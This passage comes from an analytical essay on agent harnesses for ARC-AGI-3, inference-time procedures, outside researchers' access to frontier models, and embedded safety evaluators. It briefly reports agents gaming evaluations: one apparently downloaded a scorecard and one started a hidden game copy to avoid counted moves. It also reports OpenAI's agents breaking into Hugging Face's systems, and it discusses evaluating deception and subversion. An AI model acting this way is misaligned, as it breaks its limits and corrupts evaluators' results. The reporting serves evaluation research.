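The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between harnesses is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 80.5 points when both use low effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points under the Standard harness, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions needs more thought to work them out again. The same change added 0.6 points under the Provider Adapter, where scores were already so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger gain.

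The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning is not the whole explanation. If the "none" setting switches off private reasoning, there was nothing to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still scored 61.5 points higher. In that case, compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must explain the gap. ARC Prize did not test the components separately. A single run at each setting also may not be very reliable, since "none" unexpectedly beat "low" by 17.7 points under the Standard harness.

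At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When it had to rely on notes, it developed a compressed notation. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

### Memory built by outsiders

Researchers outside the model companies had already built other forms of memory for these games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary coding agents, which can read and write files and run programs, and adds a log file. The harness records every board, action and result in the log, along with the agent's short account of its plan. Nothing in the log is summarised or deleted. When the agent needs something from an earlier level, it searches the log or writes a program to analyse it.

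On the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the scores of three leading models by 15.7 to 21.0 points, an average of 18.0. GPT-5.5, which was run five times, went from 24.0% to 41.2%. Because GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex, the agent without a log already had compaction. It probably also had retained reasoning, judging by OpenAI's description of Codex, so the log seems to have added something those features did not provide.

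Fox and colleagues also varied the tools available for using the log:

| Tools available to GPT-5.5 with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Plus text search | 27.2% |
| Plus Python | 38.3% |
| Plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When the model had the log but only a file reader, it did no better than when it had a full set of tools and no log. Most of the benefit came from letting the model write programs, a skill it had learned in training. It sometimes wrote code that replayed all the recorded moves to test its theory of the game.

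The log also made the size of the context window less important. Lowering the point at which Codex compacts the history from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 did not reduce the score of the agent with the log, which was 44.3%, but it did reduce the score of the agent without it. The same pattern held for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in a harness of about 200 lines of code. The benefit varied by game. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows most of the relevant information.

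Some other outside harnesses had the model write down its understanding of the game. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a Python simulation of each game, check it against past moves and use it to plan. The agent scored 58.12% on the public games, with up to 1,500 actions per level. Fox and colleagues rescored its runs with their limit of 500 actions per game and got 45.1%, slightly above PRO-LONG's 41.2%.

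A follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026), tested which parts of that design were necessary. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, switching to a stronger model or a higher reasoning effort often changed the score more than switching between four versions of the harness. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, even when the harness required only a written description of the game's rules. The same model had scored 38.3% on the same games in OpenAI's test. But Rodionov's agent could also run code and worked inside Codex, so its result was built on top of OpenAI's context management and does not show that outsiders can do without it.

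NVIDIA's agent system, AVO, departs further from the model company's own software, with its own main loop, a persistent memory, and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, another outside harness, completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions.

NVIDIA's headline material presents this as raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but NVIDIA cautions in the body of the post against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% is ARC Prize's official score for the model, measured on semi-private games at a specified reasoning effort with a much simpler harness. NVIDIA changed the games, the effort setting and almost everything in the harness at once, and did not test AVO without its memory.

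All these outside scores come from the public games, which newer models may have been trained on. Coding agents can also find answers in ways a game-playing model cannot. When Rodionov audited earlier versions of his harness, he found one run in which GPT-5.5 appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet, and another in which GPT-5.4 seemed to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without having them counted. He discarded those results and fixed the loopholes he had found.

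### Taking a 63-point gap apart

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) investigates which parts of the Provider Adapter matter. It first tests memory in short artificial tasks, where a model saw a fact early on and later had to choose it from ten options. gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was always right with the full history in context, but with a truncated history it was right 7.5% of the time, which is about chance. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time. A small Claude model showed the same pattern.

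This helps explain why truncation is so damaging in ARC-AGI-3. Players can't look up a game's rules and have to work them out during play. If a rule is lost to truncation, the model can rediscover it by experimenting, but each experiment uses up actions and lowers the score.

Lencevicius then ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games under four versions of the official harness. He started with the Standard version, replaced truncation with summaries, then removed the invitation to take notes, and finally added the replay of the model's private reasoning. The final version is the Provider Adapter. Each cell in the table is one counted run.

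| Version of the harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: truncation, notes invited | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summaries, notes invited | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summaries, no invitation | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter: summaries and replayed reasoning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

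The gap between the official harnesses was 62.6 points. Summaries alone recovered 43% of it, and adding replayed reasoning recovered the remaining 57%. Summaries combined with the invitation to take notes recovered 86% without replaying any reasoning. The effects of notes and replayed reasoning seem to overlap substantially, so replay looks more valuable when there are no notes. The percentages therefore can't be added together as separate contributions. Lencevicius did not run a version with both notes and replayed reasoning.

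The evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. The "summaries, no invitation" score for FT09 comes from a replacement run. The earlier run ended when the model's reasoning used up the token limit for writing a summary, leaving the summary empty. It had already cleared five of six levels and scored 71.43, and counting it instead would reduce replay's share of the gap from 57% to 35%. Under the Standard harness, two runs of the same game scored 58.17 and 18.11. He also chose games where the published gap was large, so the results do not represent all 25 games.

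The finding that summaries with notes score nearly as high as the Provider Adapter depends less on the disputed run. Their averages differ by 8.75 points, and about nine-tenths of that difference comes from CD82, where the run with summaries and notes ended in an error. The true difference could be smaller, or even zero, but with one run per game it could also be larger.

### Provider training or any adequate memory?

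If the gain depends on the exact procedure the developer used in training, outsiders can reproduce it only where the developer offers that procedure. If any adequate memory produces the gain, they can build their own and study how it works. Comparing versions of a frontier model trained with and without retained reasoning would settle which is true, but nobody has published that comparison.

The indirect evidence favours adequate memory as the explanation, at least for these games. Gemini closed most of its gap with ordinary summaries and visible notes. Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter at a setting that may leave no private reasoning to retain. Claude Opus 5 completed every public level inside NVIDIA's loop, and a plain log file helped models from three companies. These approaches probably would not all have worked so well if the models depended on one trained format.

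Some evidence also suggests that models work more smoothly in the format their developer intended. Under the two versions of the harness with summaries but no replayed reasoning, Gemini returned an empty reply or called a nonexistent tool 39 times. It did neither in 737 steps when its reasoning was replayed in Google's own format. Lencevicius treats this as a lead to follow up, since he looked into it only after seeing some runs fail. The results of inviting Gemini to take notes also support this idea. When Gemini had only summaries, it scored far better with the invitation than without it, but it didn't need the invitation when its reasoning stayed in context.

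Training still matters a great deal in a broader sense, because models have to be good enough at forming theories, writing notes and searching records before a better memory helps them much. Under the official harness, OpenAI's successive models scored 0.4% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort). The wording of the instructions may have changed between these tests, but that would hardly explain such a rise. In the benchmark's offline competition, which uses open-weight models, the leading entries build on a harness designed to carry a structured note about the game from turn to turn. Lencevicius reports that one competitor added further layers to that harness one at a time and found that almost none beat the starting version.

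The ARC-AGI-3 gains therefore depend on both training and an inference-time procedure. The training appears to contribute mostly general skill at reasoning and using tools, and to a lesser extent familiarity with a particular format. Outside researchers with API access to a strong model can rebuild much of the procedure, although they cannot see the reasoning that the provider retains. They cannot get the same gain by adding the memory to a weak model.

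### How a procedure's gain moves into the weights

Developers can turn an inference-time gain into a training-time one by running the procedure, keeping the good outputs and training the model on them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of attempts. With eight attempts, it finds at least one correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If a verifier can pick out the correct answers, the developer has a worked solution for most of the problems and can fine-tune the model to produce such solutions on the first attempt. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each task x and each successful run τ, the training adjusts the weights θ to make that run more probable:

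θ_new = argmax_θ Σ log p_θ(τ | x)

Afterwards the model may solve, for example, 50% of these problems in a single attempt, and users no longer pay for eight attempts. The real gain depends on how well the solutions generalise. The developer can then repeat the procedure with the improved model, which will solve some problems it could not solve before.

Not everything a procedure contributes can move into the weights in this way. A model trained on runs that used a calculator, like Toolformer, still needs the calculator. Training can teach a model to write useful notes about a new game, but the model has to play the game to learn what to write in them. Retained reasoning also seems to need both training and a procedure. Training with it would reward plans and conclusions that are useful many turns later, but the harness would still have to keep them in the context. OpenAI's post does not describe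 the training.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the best-known early case. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, it began as a procedure that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI then developed an internal version, under the names Q* and Strawberry, and released it as o1, a model that reasons at length without being prompted to. The paper gives no sources for the internal stage, but the outside work on GPT-3 and the release of o1 are public. The ARC Prize Foundation expects AI companies to adopt the best general ideas from today's outside harnesses in the same way, first in their own harnesses and then in their models.

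The foundation also suspects that something similar has happened to its older static grid-puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the training covers most kinds of puzzle a test might contain. The model then needs much less reasoning during the test. As evidence, the foundation cites a response from Gemini 3 that used the correct colours for the puzzles' number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The model had probably seen the puzzles or discussions of them in training, but the response does not show that Google used such a loop.

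Some of Astra's behavior may have developed the same way. In early 2026, models needed instructions in the harness to write down a game's rules and keep them up to date, while Astra writes dense notes of this kind when given only a general invitation to carry information forward. Nothing published shows whether it learned this from runs with such harnesses or from training on other work.

### Changing the harness and the weights together

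In 2026 several groups made this transfer into a repeated process, improving the harness and the weights in turn. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, applied it to two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which solved competition maths problems with the help of a Python interpreter. Each round had four steps:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks with the current harness.
2. A second language model reads the failed attempts and assigns each a cause, such as an unclear prompt, a badly described tool or a missing retry rule. If the model itself seems to be at fault, it leaves the harness alone.
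3. The system proposes small repairs to the harness. It accepts a repair only if the targeted failures become less common and performance on a separate set of tasks does not fall.
4. The model runs again with the repaired harness, and the developers fine-tune it on the successful runs.

The results cover three competitions with 30 problems each:

| Average accuracy over both models and three competitions | Score |
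|---|---|
| Original weights, harness designed by people | 54.2% |
| Original weights, harness after automatic repair | 58.5% |
| After one full round, including fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| After two full rounds | 78.9% |

Repairing the harness without changing the weights added 4.3 points, and the two rounds that included fine-tuning added another 20.4. Chen and colleagues call this a compounding effect, in which a better harness yields better training data and a stronger model makes better use of the harness. That may be right, but the experiment lacks two comparisons that would test it. They did not fine-tune the models on successful runs from the human-designed harness, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for most of the gain. They also did not report how the trained models perform with that harness.

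The missing results also matter for what the paper calls "harness debt", the risk that a model trained with a helpful harness comes to depend on it. The paper argues that rising scores show the models acquired transferable skills. But if the trained models always ran with the repaired harness, higher scores are equally consistent with dependence on it. Testing the new weights with the old harness would help distinguish transferable skills from dependence.

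Other methods differ mainly in how they alternate between training the weights and revising the harness. *WHALE* (2026) treats expected reward as a function of both, and switches between fine-tuning the weights with the harness fixed and searching for a better harness with the weights fixed. *VACE* (2026) trains the weights with reinforcement learning under the current harness, then runs the updated model on validation tasks with both the current harness and a proposed revision. It keeps the revision only if the revision scores higher, which guards against a change that suited the old weights but not the new ones.

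Even with such checks, alternation can miss improvements that require changing the model and harness together. Suppose the old model and old harness score 20%, and changing either one alone lowers the score to 15% because the new harness expects a format that only the new weights can produce. The new pair would score 60%, but a process that accepts only immediate improvements would reject both changes and never find it. *JoMoHa* (2026) notes that alternating updates alone does not ensure that the model and harness remain compatible, and proposes training both with reinforcement learning. It also notes that WHALE relies on a fixed proprietary model to suggest changes to the harness. Some of WHALE's improvement may therefore come from that model's knowledge of how to build agents.

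Outside researchers can check much of this without a frontier laboratory's help. The original Qwen3 weights are public, so another group could repeat the Co-Harness training and score all four combinations of weights and harness.

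## What outside researchers can rebuild, query or only read about

The argument's second premise is that outside researchers can rebuild inference-time mechanisms, on open-weight models or through public APIs. Whether this is true depends on what "access" means, because the word covers four abilities. Using a mechanism means running it and recording the results. Inspecting it means seeing its intermediate steps, such as the text of a model's reasoning. Changing one part of it means removing or replacing that part while keeping everything else the same. Rebuilding it means making a working version of one's own.

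A researcher may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models retain reasoning across turns by default, according to OpenAI's API documentation from November 2026, so any customer can use this feature. Customers can also use a setting to limit the model to reasoning from the current turn, then measure the difference. But the API never returns the reasoning text, so customers cannot inspect it. They can build a substitute, such as a file of notes, but they cannot tell how closely it matches the original.

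### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators who test a company's models for dangerous capabilities. The levels differ in how evaluators can interact with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

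| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in and out, raw chain of thought, checkpoints from training, a version without harmlessness training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, choice of sampling algorithm | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, risky topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Inference settings, methods of the company's own tests | Design of the agent harness, detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
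| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Gradients describe how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen measure of the output.

An ordinary API customer has less access than AL1 provides, which includes the raw chain of thought and unreleased versions of the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it freely and study its activations and gradients, as at AL3, with no time limit. But the download usually lacks the training checkpoints and the version without harmlessness training that AL1 includes, and it may come with little of the information. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 also provides the checkpoints and much of the information.

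These levels do not follow the division between training and inference. Fine-tuning, a training-time method, appears at AL2, while the design of the company's own agent harness, which is used at inference time, appears only at AL3. This is because a leak of the design could help competitors or attackers. Researchers also cannot run every inference-time procedure through an API that returns only text. Power sampling, for example, needs token probabilities.

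The next table covers the four abilities for each of six mechanisms. Special access means an agreement that lets named evaluators see more than customers can. The terms of these agreements vary.

| Mechanism | Public API | Open weights | Fully open model | Special access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Use, change and rebuild | Also read token probabilities | Same as open weights | May extend to unreleased models |
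| Open harness | All four abilities | All four | All four | May extend to unreleased models |
| Provider-held compaction | Use, switch off or replace | Build a substitute | Build a substitute | Inspect, if the terms allow |
| Hidden reasoning | Use, count tokens, sometimes read a summary | Read and edit the model's own reasoning | Also search for its origins in the training data | Read in full under some agreements |
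| Reinforcement learning | Use the finished model | Train further, compare versions if the developer released both | Inspect and rebuild the recipe | Inspect selected checkpoints and records |
| Pre-training | Use the finished model | Inspect the final weights | Inspect data and checkpoints, rebuild if funds allow | Inspect some information about the data |

### An olympiad procedure built on public APIs

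After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), several AI companies announced that their systems had done well on its problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, obtained strong results from models that any API customer could use at the time, and published their code. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but the work is still a clear example of what outsiders can do without touching the weights. Their procedure has six steps:

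1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, it checks the solution line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The software accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps having serious errors.

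The second step gets around the provider's limit on reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each new request allowed it another 32,768. An accepted solution needed at least seven requests (a draft, a revision and five checks), which together could use up to about 229,000 reasoning tokens. Harder problems took more because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution.

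Requiring five passes makes an imperfect verifier much stricter. If it misses a particular error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time. In practice the figure is probably higher, because a model that makes a mistake in a proof may overlook the same mistake when checking it. Requiring five passes also rejects more sound proofs. If the verifier rejects a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof passes all five checks only 59% of the time.

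With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six IMO problems. MathArena, a group that evaluates models on maths competitions, had independently tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7%, but five out of six problems is 83.3%. The IMO awards up to seven points per problem, and 36 of the 42 points would be 85.7%, so the figure may include a point for partial progress on the sixth problem. The baselines also look like shares of points (21.4% is nine out of 42), which makes them hard to compare with a count of solved problems. Huang and Yang say the gain isolates the contribution of their procedure, but the comparison did not hold computation equal, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

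A second test by MathArena is stronger evidence. It used the published procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code came out. The procedure scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

This partly supports the premise, since anyone can run, read and modify Huang and Yang's procedure, as well as outside harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 such as PRO-LONG. The procedure performs well, but their work doesn't show whether the companies' own olympiad systems used a similar one. Matching a company's score isn't enough to establish how the company achieved it.

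### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Hidden reasoning is the clearest obstacle to inspecting a commercial model, and Anthropic's API now shows less of the reasoning than it used to. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, in October 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned only summaries, and customers who needed the full text had to contact the sales team. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. On the newest models, the API omits even the summary unless the customer requests it.

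A separate model writes these summaries, so a researcher reads one model's account of another's reasoning. That may be enough to follow a calculation, but it is weaker evidence about whether the original model considered deceiving its user, because the researcher cannot tell what the summary left out.

Anthropic says it summarises its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for doing the same. Both companies also have a commercial motive, because a competitor could train a model on the raw reasoning. Their terms of service have restricted the use of model output to develop competing models. Researchers also can't get the raw reasoning by asking a model to write it out in the visible answer. On several recent Claude models, such a request may lead to a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

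Customers can still send the hidden reasoning back. Anthropic's API returns an encrypted copy, which the customer includes unchanged in the next request and the server decrypts. OpenAI's API works similarly, but only models of the same family can reuse each other's reasoning. Customers can count the reasoning tokens and measure how the score changes when they leave out the earlier reasoning. They cannot delete one mistaken claim from the reasoning and rerun the task, or pass reasoning from one company's model to another's.

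Open-weight models allow these experiments. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this. Researchers can therefore read, edit and replace the reasoning of gpt-oss, but not that of the stronger models OpenAI sells.

### Settings and products that limit experiments

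An experiment on how much reasoning helps would ideally run the same model with no reasoning, a little and a lot. Researchers can still switch reasoning off in Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude Opus 5.5 rejects the request. Older Claude models accept a budget of reasoning tokens. Newer models determine the length of their reasoning, and an "effort" setting guides it only loosely. Their only strict limit covers the reasoning and the visible answer together, so lowering it can cut off the answer.

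Settings can also disappear after someone has published results with them. ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra included a row with reasoning effort set to "none". Retained reasoning seemed unable to explain the large gap between the harnesses in that row. By November, OpenAI's documentation stated that the API rejects that setting for the model, so an outside researcher could not rerun the row to find the cause.

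If a harness switches reasoning on or off partway through a series of tool calls, Anthropic's API disables reasoning for that request instead of returning an error. A researcher who doesn't check whether the response contains reasoning blocks could mistake the resulting drop in performance for an effect of the harness.

For some inference-time products, outside researchers don't even know what method they would need to rebuild. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 that does more "model work" before answering and bills for the tokens. That description leaves open whether the mode runs several attempts in parallel, how many it runs, and how it chooses or combines the results. Customers can measure whether the mode is better and how much it costs. They could also build their own system that samples several answers and picks one, but matching scores wouldn't show that the two systems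 work the same way.

Outsiders cannot query a model that a company keeps for internal use, and companies sometimes give a new model to selected customers first. Even a public model can become unavailable, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did under the US export-control order. Anyone who builds a harness for a closed model can keep the harness but may lose access to the model that produced the results.

Cost is a further barrier, since an inference-time experiment can cost more than a training run. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra has 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort, and running each once cost about $358,500 in total. Running each five times, which would give some idea of how much the scores vary, would cost about $1.8 million. Researchers can greatly reduce the cost by using a cheaper model and fewer games, as Lencevicius did, but then they are studying a different model.

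### How reasoning models became reproducible

The history of reasoning models suggests that training-time mechanisms can be easier for outside researchers to study than inference-time ones, even though nobody can retrain a model through a text-only API. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and with more reasoning during use. It hid the reasoning and did not publish the recipe. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with similar results on maths, along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

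The central method was fairly simple. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. DeepSeek's paper reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company kept its training data private, so others could not repeat the run exactly, but they now knew enough to try the method.

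Small replications soon followed. In the TinyZero project, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 on computation to train a model with 3 billion weights to play a number game. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned to try combinations and check them. Another project, s1, fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems paired with reasoning written by one of Google's models, and the resulting model also reasoned at length.

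TinyZero rebuilt the reinforcement learning on a toy problem, while s1 copied the reasoning of a stronger model from Google. Copying costs little, but it reveals little about how the stronger model learned to reason. The method also depended on Google's model showing its reasoning at the time. Providers of the leading hosted models now summarize or encrypt the reasoning, which makes copying it much harder, though researchers can still use reasoning from R1 and other open-weight models.

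### Open training today

A fully open release lets outsiders inspect and change far more of the training. With Olmo 3, for example, a researcher can start from the version before reinforcement learning, change the reward or the mix of problems, and rerun that stage.

The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 would have cost about $226,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and the usual eight GPUs in each of the 28 machines. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000. Most university groups could not afford these sums, but a well-funded institute could. Both are well below the $1.8 million for five runs of the full ARC-AGI-3 comparison. Neither training figure includes pre-training, and both may be a poor guide to the cost of current runs at the leading companies, which could be far larger.

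Researchers who want to train a model also no longer need their own machines. Services such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker run the hardware, while the customer supplies the data and the training method for an open-weight model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Charnock and colleagues cite GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Customers can change the weights of such a model but never see them, so researchers can measure how the training changed the model's answers but not what it changed inside the network.

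The open models that outsiders train lag behind the best closed ones, but the gap has been fairly short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. This is DeepSeek's assessment of its own model, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate.

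When an open model matches a closed model's performance four months later, the closed model's method may still be secret. The open model can reach the same score by other means, such as more training data or reasoning copied from a stronger model. The four-month lag also starts when the public first sees the closed model, which its developer may have been using internally for some time. For o1, the performance and the method became available together because DeepSeek chose to publish both.

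Premise 2 therefore holds for inference-time procedures that someone has published or that outsiders can invent themselves. It fails for procedures hidden on a provider's servers, even though these don't change the weights. Training-time mechanisms are not always closed either, because outsiders can study training directly when they have a published recipe and an open base model. Access depends more on what a company chooses to publish than on whether the mechanism changes the weights.

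### Rules and proposals for deeper access

When a company does not publish, outsiders can learn about its systems only if the company gives some of them access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as the current state of the art, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

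Companies have often given evaluators much less time. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. Weak elicitation can then make a model look safer than it is.

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible now and think existing safeguards can handle most of these risks. For example, a company can let evaluators fine-tune a model or examine its internal activity through a special interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

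*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that independent auditors check the company as a whole. They could examine model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and could interview staff. Four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and recommends the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and could gain work from such a scheme.

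METR, a non-profit, had already received deeper access for limited exercises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and approved which non-public information it could disclose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

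Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught that incident, which arose earlier in development. It also notes that some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and has since become one of OpenAI's assessors, so it has a stake in the question.

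### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenAI then published principles for such work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

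Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they contain.

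METR has the deepest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

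OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
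- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations during a six-week pilot on site, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of this exceeds what companies had offered before. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They also knew of no outside evaluator that had tested white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, on a closed model. Apollo Research now has four months, and Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models.

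Critics still argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors but finds that they have far less access than an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that the company can withhold information from Apollo Research and choose which staff its assessors speak to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Under the terms of Apollo Research's assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the team can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

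The agreements concern risk, so they do not require anyone to explain where a model's capabilities came from. Anthropic's agreement explicitly excludes the architecture, and the company describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators might therefore establish that a training run encouraged deception without giving other researchers enough detail to reproduce the run.

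METR's access at OpenAI could still help researchers measure how training and procedure interact in a frontier model, which they cannot do with published models. METR can sample relevant checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and examine records of the model's behaviour in training. In principle, it could compare an early and a late checkpoint under the same harness, then repeat the comparison with another harness. However, its agreed task is to look for misaligned behaviour, and it would need OpenAI's cooperation to publish a result about capabilities.

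## Whether results from small and open models carry over to frontier systems

The argument's third premise is that findings from models that outside researchers can access also hold for frontier systems. Many published results come from models some way behind the frontier. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper lagged the frontier of its time by 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

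A result from a small model can carry over to a frontier model in three respects. The mechanism may raise both models' scores, the gains may be about the same size, and alignment-relevant behaviour, such as honesty, keeping within set limits or gaming a test, may change in the same way. A result could carry over in only the first respect. For example, a memory file could raise a small model's score by 3 points and a frontier model's by 30, and make only the frontier model more likely to exploit a flaw in the test.

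### Extra tokens on older and newer models

Evaluators usually limit the tokens or turns an agent can use, to keep tests affordable. These limits used to matter little, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on joint work with the security company Irregular. Many older models soon stopped making progress anyway, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

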